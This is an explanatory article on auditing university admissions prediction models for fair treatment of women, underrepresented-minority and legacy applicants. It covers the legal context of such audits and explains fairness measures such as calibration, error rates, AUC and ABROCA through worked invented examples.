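# Subgroup audits of university admissions algorithms: female, underrepresented-minority and legacy applicants

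## How prediction models sort university applications

Some universities in the United States use statistical models to help sort or score applications. Developers usually build these models from the university's past admissions decisions or the scores its application readers gave. Researchers have begun to run subgroup audits, which check how the models treat particular groups of applicants, such as women, minorities and the children of alumni.

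### Selective admissions and holistic review

Most American colleges accept most of the people who apply. Klasik (2025) reports in *College Admissions* that 21% of colleges were in the three most competitive categories of the 2019 Barron's ratings, and that these colleges account for only 11% of enrolments. Sorting applications is mainly a problem at these colleges, where qualified applicants far outnumber places.

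A selective college usually runs at least two rounds of admissions. Under early decision, a student applies to one college in the autumn, hears back in mid-December and must enrol if admitted. Under regular decision, students can apply to several colleges, with deadlines around the start of January and answers by early April. *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions* (Bloem, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) is a survey by the College Board, which runs the SAT. It found that 97% of colleges that admit fewer than 40% of applicants offer regular decision and 66% offer early decision. *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests* (Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims, 2023) studied an unnamed selective institution that admitted 28.1% of its 1,508 early applicants and 9.4% of its 11,740 regular applicants in 2019–20.

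Nearly all selective colleges use some form of holistic review, in which people read the whole application, not only the grades and test scores. At the institution that Lee and colleagues studied, an application included a personal essay, two more essays written for the college, lists of activities and honours, letters from two teachers and a counsellor, a profile of the high school, a transcript and mid-year grades. Klasik notes that colleges differ in how they weigh these things and in how far they judge applicants against what their own high schools offered. Holistic review takes time at all of these colleges. At the institution in Lee and colleagues' study, admission staff and outside readers had about one month for the early round and three for the regular one.

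### Sorting by test score

Because they have so much to read, many admissions offices have used SAT or ACT scores (the two standard entrance exams) to decide which applications to read first. The institution studied by Lee and colleagues used a model that relied on the SAT to divide applications into Top, Middle and Bottom pools. Readers started with the Top pool, but every application was read. In 2019–20 the Top pool held 56.6% of all applicants and 83.1% of admitted students. The admission rate was therefore roughly 17% in the Top pool and 4.5% in the other two combined, so the scores helped predict the decision, though more than 250 admitted students came from the lower pools.

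Test scores rise with family income and high school resources, which is the usual criticism of them. Klasik adds that they can also help colleges find promising students from poorly resourced schools. When test sites closed during the pandemic, most colleges made scores optional, and Bloem and colleagues found that 71% still did so in the 2024–25 cycle. Under these policies, admissions offices can no longer rank all applicants by score, and the applicants who submit scores are a self-selected group. Lee and colleagues built their model to address this problem.

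### From an application to a probability

An admissions classifier is a model that estimates from an application how likely the applicant is to be admitted. Lee and colleagues' classifier is a good example because they describe each step. They tested it only on past data, and no officer used it to read a live application.

The researchers turned each of the 13,248 applications from the 2019–20 cycle into a row of numbers. Numerical fields, such as grade average, could be used almost unchanged. Each field with categories, such as intended major, became a set of columns with a 1 for the category that applied and a 0 for the others. Applicants' descriptions of their activities and honours became word counts, weighted so that words common to most applications counted for little. The resulting 1,434 columns included gender, ethnic background, parents' education, application round and legacy status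 (whether a relative attended the institution). The researchers left out SAT and ACT scores to imitate a test-optional year. They also had no access to transcripts, recommendation letters or college-specific essays, which are a large part of what human readers consider.

Each row then needs a label, the outcome that the model has to predict. Lee and colleagues labeled applicants as admitted if the college made them an offer, even a conditional one. They labeled everyone else as denied, including people who were on the waiting list or had withdrawn. A strong student who withdrew after a December offer from another college would therefore be labeled as denied.

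Next they split the applications at random. They used 80% of them, the training data, to build the model and held back the remaining 2,650, the test data, to evaluate it. A flexible model can closely reproduce the decisions in its training data and still do badly on new applicants, so its results on the training data would overstate its performance. Both sets came from the same year, so Lee and colleagues concede that performance on the test data may be a poor guide to another year, when applicants or policies have changed.

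The model itself is a set of decision trees. One tree is a short chain of yes-or-no questions about the row (did the student apply early? is the grade average above a certain value?) that ends in a number. The program builds a small tree, compares the predictions with the real decisions, builds another tree to correct part of the remaining error, and goes on in this way, a method called gradient boosting. If *x* is an applicant's row and *F*(*x*) is the sum of the numbers from all the trees, the estimated probability of admission is

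*p*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*F*(*x*)))

which always lies between 0 and 1. This number estimates what the college's officers would have decided, judging by what they decided on similar files. It contains no direct information about how the student would do at the college, since nobody gave the program any data on that.

### From a probability to a pool

To sort applicants, the office needs a threshold, a cut-off that turns each estimated probability into a category. Applicants at or above it go into the Top pool. The threshold need not be 0.5, and an office may prefer to choose it by how many files it wants in the pool. Lee and colleagues did this to compare the model fairly with the older SAT-based sort. That sort had put 1,509 of the 2,650 test applicants into the Top pool, so they ranked the same applicants by estimated probability and took the first 1,509.

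The college had admitted only 309 of those 2,650 people, so even a perfect model's Top pool of 1,509 would have included at least 1,200 applicants the college did not admit. Applications in the Top pool are read early, but most of these applicants will still not get an offer.

The same ranking can produce a score from 1 to 10. The 10% of applicants with the highest probabilities go into Pool 10, the next 10% into Pool 9, and so on down to Pool 1. The proportion of likely admits can fall steeply from one pool to the next. Lee and colleagues give a hypothetical example of 50% in Pool 10 and 20% in Pool 9. They would show admissions officers an applicant's pool and its expected admission rate, but not the individual probabilities. They argue that in a pool with a 90% rate, nine of ten applicants might be certain to get in and the tenth certain not to, but the model lacks the information to distinguish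 them.

### What an office does with the output

The mildest use is to order the reading, as the SAT pools did. Somebody still reads every file, and a mistake by the model means that an applicant's turn comes later, when the college may have filled more of the class. (Whether a low score also sways the officer who sees it is a separate matter.)

A model can also act as a second reader, scoring part of the application alongside a person. The office then compares the two scores. A mistake does harm if it goes undetected in the comparison, so the risk depends heavily on how large a disagreement the office tolerates before it calls in another reader.

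In the third use, the model's output decides the outcome and no person looks at the file. Shortlisting falls between this and ordering. Lee and colleagues point to a 2014 study in which Waters and Miikkulainen used a simpler statistical model on graduate computer science applications at the University of Texas at Austin, to reduce both reading time and the number of applications to review. A person may formally make every decision under such a system, but an applicant low on the list has much less chance of a proper reading. Lee and colleagues distance their own proposal from this approach.

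### Who uses such tools now

The best-documented system in current use is Virginia Tech's, which uses a model as a second reader of application essays. The university announced in July 2025 that it would pair human readers with a model developed by its own researchers (Virginia Tech, 2025). Its *FAQs* (Virginia Tech, 2025) cite the volume of applications as a reason, with a record 57,622 first-year applications for autumn 2025, 10.2% more than the year before. Gecker (2025) describes the process in an Associated Press report, *After mass AI college-cheating freakout, many admissions offices are using it*. Two people used to score each of an applicant's four short essays. The model, trained on past essays and the scoring rubric, has replaced one of them, and a second person steps in if the model and the human reader differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale. Juan Espinoza, the vice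 provost in charge of enrolment, said that the change saves at least 8,000 hours, which is roughly the time needed to score about 230,000 essays at two minutes each.

The University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill has been less forthcoming about its use of AI. Its student newspaper, The Daily Tar Heel (2025), reported in January that the admissions office was using a commercial essay-scoring engine from Measurement Incorporated. The company trains the engine on the scores of its most accurate human raters. The university says that the essay score is one of several it uses and that an evaluator reads every essay. According to Gecker, the story drew a wave of complaints from applicants, parents and students, and the university then updated its admissions website, which now describes AI programs that provide "data points" about the essay and the transcript. The Daily Tar Heel later reported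 a maximum budget of $53,000 for essay scoring in the 2024–25 cycle, after first-year applications had risen 57% over five cycles.

Both essay scorers predict the mark a human rater would give, not the college's decision, so neither is strictly an admissions classifier. Other universities use AI for simpler tasks. North Carolina State uses it to summarise data from the application and transcript before a person reads the file, according to ABC11's *AI is new tool for some universities and colleges*. Stony Brook uses it to review transcripts and was testing summaries of essays and recommendation letters when Gecker wrote.

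Estimates of how common these practices are depend heavily on who is asked. The widely repeated figure that about half of admissions offices used AI by 2023 comes from a survey that the website Intelligent.com commissioned that September and published as *8 in 10 colleges will use AI in admissions by 2024*. Of its 399 respondents, 56% said their school used AI in admissions; excluding the fifth who worked at private high schools, the figure was 50%. The respondents came from an online panel and qualified by rating themselves very knowledgeable about their schools' admissions. Among those whose schools used AI, 87% said it sometimes or always made final decisions, which is very hard to reconcile with anything universities have disclosed.

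Bloem and colleagues asked admissions leaders in July 2025 about each use separately and got different results. A third of colleges had AI chatbots, but only 5% used AI to sort and process applications, 3% to analyse written materials and 1% to score them. Another 16% were considering automated scoring. These are much better figures for application review because most respondents ran the offices in question. However, only 345 of about 2,800 institutions responded, and fewer than 280 answered the questions on AI, so 1% represents two or three colleges. Some offices may also prefer not to disclose their use of AI. Gecker found that not all colleges were eager to talk about it.

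### The question Congress has asked

On 7 September 2026 Tim Walberg, chairman of the House Committee on Education and Workforce, wrote to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out audits and investigations for Congress. He asked how colleges use AI in choosing students and scholarship holders, how widespread the practice is, how colleges monitor it to ensure that the outputs "are accurate and treat applicants impartially", and how they deal with applicants' own use of AI. His letter cites the 9.4 million first-year applications that students sent in 2025–26 through the Common Application, a platform that many colleges share. It also cites conflicting accounts of how colleges use AI. Some colleges insist that it only supplements human review, while other reports suggest that some use it, or are considering using it, for final decisions. Walberg told the Daily Signal that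 he hoped the answers would help determine "whether Congress should act" (Mitchell, 2026, *House Ed Committee Investigates How AI Affects College Admissions*). The GAO does not appear to have published a reply by early December. Later in September the advocacy group Student Defense issued a report that lists bias among the risks and urges colleges to settle their policies and governance before they adopt a product, according to a summary in Inside Higher Ed (Sanchez, 2026, *Student Protections Haven’t Kept Up With Higher Ed’s Adoption of AI*).

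A subgroup audit is one way for a college to answer Walberg's question about impartial treatment. The auditor splits the model's results for a set of applicants by group, then compares the groups' results with one another and with a standard, usually the college's actual decisions. For each group, the auditor checks whether the model ranks members lower, or makes more mistakes about them, than the college's own decisions would suggest. Lee and colleagues did this for female, underrepresented-minority and legacy applicants among the 2,650 applications in their test data.

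## Choosing the groups to audit

Lee and colleagues call female, underrepresented-minority (URM) and legacy applicants "key subgroups" but give no reason for the choice. The reasons that could justify it differ by group. Federal law limits how colleges may use an applicant's race and, at public colleges, sex. It does not protect the children of alumni, and an auditor who includes them usually suspects that the model ranks them too high. The groups also differ greatly in size. Of the 2,650 applicants in the test data, 29.2% were women (about 774 people), 14.6% were URM applicants (387) and 3.0% were legacy applicants (80).

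### Women

Title IX, the 1972 law against sex discrimination in federally funded education, covers undergraduate admissions at public colleges but still exempts private ones. Creps (2026), in *Examining the Private Undergraduate Admission Exemption to Title IX’s Prohibition*, recounts that private colleges lobbied for the exemption because they feared that admitting more women would lower academic standards, upset alumni and deter donors. Comparing how a model treats men and women can therefore reveal unlawful treatment at a public college, but at a private one it may only show that the model has learned a preference the college is free to have, and people will disagree about whether that is a fault.

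Whether women or men are more likely to be disadvantaged varies by college. Women made up less than 30% of applicants at the institution that Lee and colleagues studied, an unusually low share, and it admitted them at a higher rate than men. Across the 857 co-educational colleges in Creps's data, women sent 59.1% of applications at the average public college in 2022–23 and 55.7% at the average private one, and at individual private colleges the share ranged from 15% to 80%. Where women are the majority of applicants, officers may favour men to keep the class balanced. Creps, who spent nearly a decade as an admissions officer at two highly selective private colleges, describes seeing committees move women they had already selected to the waiting list, or reject them, and give the places to men they had at first turned down.

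The statistical evidence for a preference for men is weaker than the anecdotal evidence. Creps modelled the gap between male and female admission rates at each college and found that the more selective private colleges admitted men at relatively higher rates. The article reports that this gap differs by about five percentage points between a private college that admits 10% of applicants and one that admits 70%, but that figure uses only the coefficient specific to private colleges. Adding the coefficient for all colleges, which has the opposite sign, reduces the difference to a little over two points, and the result is nearly the same in the 2019 data. As Creps acknowledges, college averages also cannot separate a preference for men from differences between male and female applicants.

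An audit that reports results only for female applicants assumes that they are the ones at risk. Reporting separate results for men, women, and applicants who gave another answer or none would avoid this assumption with almost no extra work.

### Underrepresented minorities

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids race discrimination in any programme that receives federal money, and nearly every college receives it. The Constitution's equal protection clause also binds public colleges. Both protect people of every race. Colleges use "underrepresented minority" (URM), which is not a legal category, for groups whose share of students is below their share of the population, usually Black, Hispanic and Native American applicants. Each college decides which groups to include, and Lee and colleagues do not say which ones they counted.

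The underrepresented-minority (URM) category combines people with very different chances of reaching a selective college. Garcia (2026), in *Washington Wants More Race Data From Colleges*, cites an analysis of access to Advanced Placement (AP) courses, the college-level classes that selective colleges like to see. More than 35% of Indigenous high school students attend a school that offers none, compared with roughly 16% of Black students and a national average of about 15%. A classifier that gives weight to AP results could therefore rank Indigenous applicants low, and the URM average would hardly change because they are few. Garcia adds that "Hispanic or Latino" also combines various groups.

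The way a model's inputs are coded can also merge small groups. Lee and colleagues combined some answers that fewer than 1% of applicants gave into a single value, "RARE". If Native American applicants made up less than 1% of the pool, the classifier may have been unable to distinguish them from other small groups.

Merging groups can conceal large differences between them, as an invented example shows. Suppose the URM group consists of 300 Hispanic and 100 Black applicants, and the model places 60% of the Hispanic applicants and 40% of the Black applicants in the Top pool. The URM rate is then 220 out of 400, or 55%. The other applicants are 1,000 white and 1,000 Asian American students, whom the model places in the Top pool at rates of 65% and 45%, so their combined rate is also 55%. An audit that compares URM applicants with everyone else would find no difference, despite a 20-point gap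 between Hispanic and Black applicants and another between white and Asian American applicants.

The second of these gaps matters because the treatment of Asian American applicants has been the most heavily litigated question in admissions for a decade. Students for Fair Admissions sued Harvard, alleging that it held them to a higher standard than white applicants. In 2019 the trial court found that Harvard's officers gave Asian American applicants lower "personal ratings" on average, but it did not find intentional discrimination. Grossman, Tomkins and colleagues (2024), in *The disparate impacts of college admissions policies on Asian American applicants*, examined about 686,000 applications that Asian American and white students sent to selective colleges. Asian American applicants had 28% lower odds of attending one of the most selective colleges in the data than white applicants with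 similar test scores, grades and activities. The odds were 49% lower for students of South Asian descent.

The researchers traced part of the difference to two practices. White applicants were much more likely to be legacies, and the colleges seemed less likely to admit students from regions where a high share of applicants were Asian American. Neither practice requires an officer to look at anyone's race, and a classifier could learn both from past decisions. Essays and recommendation letters might account for some of the remaining gap. Still, the study gives an auditor good reason to report results for Asian American and white applicants separately, and to subdivide the Asian American group if it is large enough.

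### Race data after the 2023 decision

On 29 June 2023, the Supreme Court ruled in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* that the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina were unlawful. A college may no longer count an applicant's race itself as a reason to admit, but it may consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, if it treats this as evidence of that person's character or abilities. The change was small for many public colleges, since nine states had already banned race-based affirmative action at public colleges, according to Brookings' *How widespread is the practice of giving special consideration to relatives*. Chief Justice Roberts also criticised the racial categories themselves in his opinion, calling the grouping of all Asian students overbroad and "Hispanic" arbitrary or undefined. This is close to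 the statistical objection to URM.

Lee and colleagues' main classifier used data from 2019–20 and took race as an input. Since the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling against race-conscious admissions, a college would find it very hard to defend using such a model to sort applicants. Colleges can still hold race data to check a model, because the ruling concerns how they decide and does not forbid them to collect applicants' race. Federal reporting requires them to have it. The Common Application has let colleges hide applicants' race from their application readers since 2023, and an office can join it to the model's scores afterwards, when an auditor needs averages by group.

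The legal risk comes mostly from what the college does after the audit. If the audit finds that the model ranks Black applicants lower than past decisions would suggest, correcting a data error that caused the problem should be safe, since the correction applies to everyone. Setting a lower threshold for Black applicants would use race in deciding, which the Court has ruled out. It is less clear whether a college may build several models without race and pick the one whose Top pool has the racial make-up it prefers. The 2023 opinion does not address this, and a lawyer could argue either side.

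Enforcement may also discourage colleges from auditing their models by race. Peck-Suzuki (2026), in *Yale community mobilizes against reported Justice Dept. settlement*, reports that the Justice Department accused Yale of continuing to consider race in medical school admissions. Griffith (2026), in *Rewriting Racial Equality*, a critical account published at Rutgers University, describes a wider effort by the Trump administration to redefine race discrimination. If a college records racial differences in its model's output, investigators could ask for that record. Some general counsels will probably advise against keeping one, but without those figures the college would struggle to show that its model treats applicants fairly.

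The European Union is more explicit. Its AI Act lists systems intended to determine admission to educational institutions as high-risk, and the European Commission gives automated review of applications, transcripts and test scores as an example. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties that come with this label to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The same regulation widened a permission to use sensitive data, such as racial or ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias. Under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 4a*, both a system's developer and an institution using it may process such data where strictly necessary, if other data (including synthetic or anonymised data) would not do. They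 must protect the data, keep it from other parties, record why they needed it and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The article does not require anyone to check for bias. Sex, family income and parents' education are not on the list of sensitive categories, so a university can compare groups defined by these characteristics under ordinary data protection rules.

### Legacy applicants

With legacy applicants the auditor's worry usually runs in the opposite direction. Colleges that favour them do so deliberately. Brookings explains that a college may take a family tie as a sign that the applicant will accept an offer, which lets it fill the class with fewer offers and look more selective, and that these students may be more willing to pay full tuition. Research has found that such policies favour white and wealthy applicants, as Higher Ed Dive noted in 2024. A classifier that learns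 from the resulting decisions can carry the preference into its ranking, even if nobody in the office intends it to. (How large the preference is at particular colleges is a question for the discussion of past decisions.)

Legacy preference has become less common but remains concentrated at the colleges most likely to need help sorting applications. *Legacy Preferences Have Declined but Persist at Highly Selective Colleges* (Alonso, 2026) summarises a report by James Murphy of Class Action, an organisation that campaigns against elitism in higher education. Of more than 1,700 four-year institutions, about half considered legacy status in 2015 and 23% did in 2024. Among the 89 that admit a quarter of applicants or fewer, 57% still did. Murphy also notes that some colleges have stopped publishing the legacy share of each new class. Outsiders can do little to check how a model treats legacy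 applicants at those colleges, so the colleges have to run the audit themselves.

Five states have banned legacy preferences. Colorado, Virginia and Illinois forbid them only at public colleges, while Maryland forbids them at all colleges, according to NAICU's *Illinois Becomes Fourth State to Pass Legacy Ban* (2024). California's public institutions had dropped the practice long before the state's 2024 law extended the ban to private non-profit ones, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *States get bolder about banning legacy admissions*. That law sets no punishment. Colleges had to file their first compliance reports by 30 June 2026, and the state will publish the names of those that broke the rule, according to JURIST's *California bans donor preference university admissions*.

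Further bans look unlikely in the short term. In September 2026, *‘Utter paralysis’: Legacy admissions ban faces tough road in Congress* (McLean, 2026) reported that state bills had stalled and that bipartisan bills in Congress had doubtful prospects. One of these, the MERIT Act, was introduced in the Senate in July. It would prohibit preferences for relatives of alumni and donors as a condition of accreditation, but it defines a preference as a decision in which the relationship is "the determinative factor" (*Young joins bipartisan contingent of senators to target legacy admissions*, Ripon Advance, 2026). A college that used legacy status as one consideration among many could argue that it complied.

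Where legacy preference is banned, an audit has to identify legacy applicants to check whether the model still favors them. A Maryland college that trains a classifier on decisions from before 2024, for example, is training it on a preference that is now illegal. The legacy group may still leave out some of the people who benefit. "Legacy" can mean only the children of graduates, or it can include grandchildren and siblings. Donors' children may not be legacies, and an ordinary application has no box to identify them.

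### Applicants who do not state their race or sex

Every comparison so far assumes that the auditor knows who belongs to which group. But applicants may decline to say, and growing numbers of students choose not to disclose their race, according to *What We Can—and Can’t—Learn About College Enrollment Trends* (2026) from the Institute for Higher Education Policy. The auditor cannot assume that these people resemble the ones who answer, since some may expect the answer to hurt them and others may object to the question.

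The simplest way to handle applicants who give no race is to drop them, but this can mislead badly. Suppose 300 applicants identify as URM and the model puts 150 of them, or 50%, in the Top pool. Another 200 give no race, and the model puts 100 of those in the Top pool. If those 100 were all URM and the other 100 were not, the true URM figure would be 250 out of 400, or 62.5%. If only the other 100 were URM, it would be 150 out of 400, or 37.5%. Both extremes are implausible, but an auditor who reports 50% and leaves out the 200 gives the reader no idea of the range.

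Counting applicants who do not report their race as non-URM mixes an unknown number of URM applicants into the comparison group. Guessing race from names or neighbourhoods introduces errors that are more common for some groups than for others. The most defensible approach is probably to report non-respondents as a separate group and publish upper and lower limits for the other groups' results. The same applies to sex, though the effect will be small if few people leave it blank.

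Applicants who decline to give their race can also affect the model. Lee and colleagues filled each missing value with a placeholder and added a column to mark that it was missing. A classifier can therefore learn that applicants who left a question blank were admitted more or less often than others, and rank them higher or lower as a result. The researchers do not report how many applicants gave no race, or whether they counted them as URM or non-URM.

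### Grounds for choosing

Which groups an audit should cover depends on its purpose. An audit meant to find illegal treatment should compare each racial group with the others, including white applicants, because the law protects all of them. At public colleges, it should also compare men with women and, in states that ban legacy preferences there, legacy applicants with other applicants. There is no particular reason for such an audit to use the underrepresented-minority category. It would also leave out first-generation and low-income applicants, since federal law does not protect either group as such.

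An auditor concerned with past harm would start from the history of the institution and its region. That leads to more specific groups than URM, such as Native American applicants at a university built on land taken from their nations, or women at a college that excluded them until the 1970s. Past harm is also the most natural argument for including low-income applicants, whom sorting by test score has disadvantaged. But people disagree about which harms count, and history is a poor guide to new problems. For example, the case for reporting Asian American applicants separately rests mainly on evidence about recent admissions.

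Lee and colleagues' audit fits best with a third ground, the institution's own goals. They wanted to know whether the model sorts applicants as the college's officers would, so they counted it in the model's favour that its Top pool was closer than the SAT-based sort's to the admitted class in its share of legacy applicants. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026), which urges colleges to end legacy and donor preferences, would presumably see the same result as a warning. An audit should therefore state in advance which direction of difference would be a problem for each group. Goals also change. For example, a college that has just dropped its legacy preference no longer wants its model to match last year's class.

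Auditors often choose groups based on the data available. Sex, race and legacy status are fields in the application, so they are easy to report. Availability does not fully explain the choice in this case, because Lee and colleagues also had data on first-generation status, parents' education and fee waivers. They acknowledge that their audit leaves out first-generation, low-income and international applicants and specific racial and ethnic groups. A less obvious limit is that, before building the model, they removed athletes and military officer trainees whom the university had recruited before they applied. Athletic recruitment is another well-known preference in selective admissions, but its effect on a model cannot be studied without data on the recruits.

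## Measures used to compare groups

After choosing the groups, the auditor must choose how to compare them. Most of the common measures are simple fractions, but they measure different things, and a classifier that treats two groups equally by one measure will usually treat them unequally by another. An invented example shows this. Groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each. The college admitted 200 from group A and 100 from group B, so the base rates (the share of each group admitted) are 20% and 10%. A classifier gave every applicant one of four estimated probabilities of admission.

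| Estimated probability | Group A: applicants (admitted) | Group B: applicants (admitted) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 80 (64) | 40 (32) |
| 0.40 | 240 (96) | 120 (48) |
| 0.10 | 330 (33) | 40 (4) |
| 0.02 | 350 (7) | 800 (16) |

Anyone at 0.40 or above goes into the Top pool, which therefore holds 320 applicants from group A and 160 from group B.

### Places in the Top pool

A group's share of the Top pool is the number of its members in the pool divided by the total number of people in the pool. Group B's share is 160/480, or 33%. This is lower than its share of applicants (50%) but equal to its share of the admitted class (100 of 300), so the auditor has to specify which comparison applies. Lee and colleagues used the admitted class. That comparison becomes less useful as the pool grows, because a pool containing every applicant would have the same make-up as the applicants, however good the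 model. The share also doesn't depend on which members of a group are in the pool. Group B's share would still be 33% if the college had rejected all 160 group B applicants in the pool.

The selection rate is the number of a group's members in the Top pool divided by the number who applied, which is 32% for group A and 16% for group B. Equal selection rates across groups are called statistical parity, demographic parity or independence. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) describes this measure as well suited to admissions, where a college may want, or the law may require, equal proportions from each group. For race, American law now weighs against this. When base rates differ, even a classifier that never makes an error fails the measure (Wu, Blume and Yeung, 2025, *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*). Here a perfect model would select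 20% of group A and 10% of group B.

### Agreement with the college's decisions

The next measures compare the model's ranking with the college's decisions. A false positive is an applicant whom the model placed in the Top pool and the college rejected. A false negative is an applicant whom the model placed below that pool and the college admitted. Neither term is a judgment about whether the applicant deserved a place.

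Much of the literature on these measures concerns criminal justice, where a false positive is a person wrongly labelled dangerous, so a high false positive rate harms the group. In admissions, a false positive is closer to a benefit, because the applicant is read early and then rejected, as they would have been anyway, while an applicant who is a false negative has to wait to be read. An auditor who suspects that a model over-promotes legacy applicants should therefore look at their false positive rate.

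With TP for true positives (in the Top pool and admitted), FP for false positives, FN for false negatives and TN for true negatives (placed lower and rejected), the measures are:

| Measure | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture rate | TP / (TP + FN) | 160/200 = 80% | 80/100 = 80% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 160/800 = 20% | 80/900 = 9% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 160/320 = 50% | 80/160 = 50% |
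| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all | 800/1,000 = 80% | 900/1,000 = 90% |

The capture rate is the share of admitted applicants whom the model had put in the Top pool. Precision is the share of the Top pool that the college later admitted. When the pool is larger than the admitted class, precision has a ceiling below 100%, which was about 20% in Lee and colleagues' test data.

Equal precision alone is a weak guarantee of fairness. Kizilcec and Lee (2020) make this point in *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* using a model that predicts which students will drop out, and it also applies to admissions. Suppose the admissions model put only two group B applicants in the Top pool and the college admitted one of them. Precision would still be 50%, but the capture rate would be 1%.

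Accuracy is a worse measure because at a selective college most of the correct predictions are rejections. A model that put nobody from group B in the Top pool would be 90% accurate for that group, better than its 80% for group A. Two groups can also have equal accuracy but very different capture rates. If the model captured 20 of group B's 100 admitted applicants and put 120 rejected applicants in the pool, it would make 200 errors, as it does in group A. Accuracy would be 80% in both groups, but the capture rate would be 80% in group A and 20% in group B.

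### Calibration within a group

A classifier is calibrated within a group if, for every estimated probability *s*, the college admitted a fraction *s* of the group's members with that estimate. Calibration within every group means that P(admitted | score = *s*, group = *g*) = *s* for every score and every group. The invented classifier is exactly calibrated in both groups, since the college admitted 80% of those at 0.80, 40% of those at 0.40 and so on. In real data, few applicants have identical scores, so auditors sort applicants into score bands and compare the average prediction in each band with the actual admission rate.

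Calibration lets an admissions officer read a score the same way for everyone. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) observe in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that without calibration, a decision-maker has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently depending on their group.

A calibrated score can still be very crude. A model that gave every applicant their group's overall rate, 0.20 in group A and 0.10 in group B, would be perfectly calibrated, but any cutoff between the two would put all of group A and none of group B in the Top pool. Calibration also does not ensure equal precision, because precision depends on the mix of scores above the cutoff. If all 160 of group B's Top-pool applicants scored 0.40, the model could still be calibrated, but the group's precision would be 40%.

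### Why the measures conflict

In the example, capture rate, precision and calibration are equal across the groups, while selection rate and false positive rate are not. A better model could not remove this conflict unless it made no false positives at all, as some algebra shows. Take a group of *n* applicants with base rate *p*. The college admitted *np* of them, and the model captured TPR × *np*, where TPR (true positive rate) is the capture rate. If PPV (positive predictive value) is the precision, the Top pool holds (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each captured applicant. Multiplying gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the *n*(1 − *p*) applicants whom the college rejected gives

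FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

With a precision of 0.5, the middle factor is 1, so the false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.111 × 0.8, or about 0.09, for group B. The base rates come from the college's decisions, so the model cannot change them. For group B to have a false positive rate of 0.20 at the same precision, its capture rate would have to be 180%, which is impossible. Lowering the cutoff for group B would not equalise both rates, because it would also raise the group's capture rate above 80%. To match both of group A's rates, the office would have to use a worse model for group B, one that put 180 rejected applicants in the Top pool along with the 80 admitted ones. Group B's precision would then be 31%.

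Chouldechova published this identity in a study of COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The company behind the score replied that a high-risk rating was equally precise for both groups. Both findings held in the data, where 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended.

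Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result for scores without a cutoff. They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people with the positive outcome have the same average score in both groups, and so do people with the negative outcome. A score can meet all three only if the groups' base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

Let *a* be the average score of admitted applicants and *r* that of rejected ones, and suppose both are the same in the two groups. In a calibrated group, the average score equals the base rate *p*, so *p* = *pa* + (1 − *p*)*r*. This holds for both *p* = 0.2 and *p* = 0.1 only if *a* = 1 and *r* = 0. In the example, rejected applicants average 0.13 in group A and 0.06 in group B. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved a version in which the conditions hold only approximately, and the theorem covers scores that people give too.

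Measures used to compare groups can give conflicting results on real admissions data. In *Trading off performance and human oversight in algorithmic policy*, Nielsen, Raaschou-Pedersen and colleagues (2024) trained models on Danish students who enrolled between 2006 and 2016 to predict who would complete a degree, and tested them on the 2017 intake. They compared groups by sex, immigrant background and socioeconomic status. For every model and attribute, they could not reject the hypothesis that students with similar scores graduated at similar rates regardless of group, but for nearly every combination they rejected the hypotheses of equal error rates and equal average scores. The differences mostly went against historically disadvantaged groups, though for sex they went against men.

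When base rates differ between groups, a gap in one measure is weak evidence of a fault in the model. The auditor needs to know how large a gap the base rates alone would produce.

### AUC and ABROCA

The AUC, like calibration but unlike the other measures so far, does not depend on the cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC stands for "area under the curve", meaning the ROC curve, which plots the capture rate against the false positive rate as the cutoff moves from strict to lenient. In the example, the AUC is 0.85 within group A and 0.88 within group B.

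Two groups can have the same AUC even when their admitted applicants have very different chances of an early reading. For example, two groups might each have 100 applicants, ten of whom the college admitted. In the first group, the model ranks eight of the ten above everyone else and the other two last. In the second, it ranks 18 rejected applicants first, then the ten admitted ones, then the remaining 72 rejected applicants. Both groups have an AUC of 0.80, but if the Top pool takes the first 15 applicants from each group, it includes eight of the ten admitted applicants from the first group and none from the second.

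A ranking with a higher AUC can do worse at the cutoff. In an example from *The Misuse of AUC* (Kwegyir-Aggrey, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023), with ten cases and a cutoff in the middle, a ranking with an AUC of 0.84 gets 60% of cases right and one with an AUC of 0.64 gets 80%. The AUC also does not reflect how rare admission is. According to *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), an AUC of 0.70 goes with a precision of about 70% when half of cases are positive, 25% when a tenth are and 10% when 3% are. *On Fixing the Right Problems in Predictive Analytics* (2024), a reply to *The Misuse of AUC*, objects that such criticisms apply to any single measure. That objection is fair, and precision at one cutoff would also leave out a great deal. But an admissions office that sorts applicants by score uses particular cutoffs, and the AUC averages over many that the office will never use.

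ABROCA (Absolute Between-ROC Area) deals with part of the problem. Gardner, Brooks and Baker (2019), in *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis*, proposed it because ROC curves often cross, so that a model's advantage for one group at strict cutoffs cancels out its advantage for the other at lenient ones. Their measure adds up the distance between the curves regardless of which is higher:

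ABROCA = ∫₀¹ |ROC_A(*f*) − ROC_B(*f*)| d*f*

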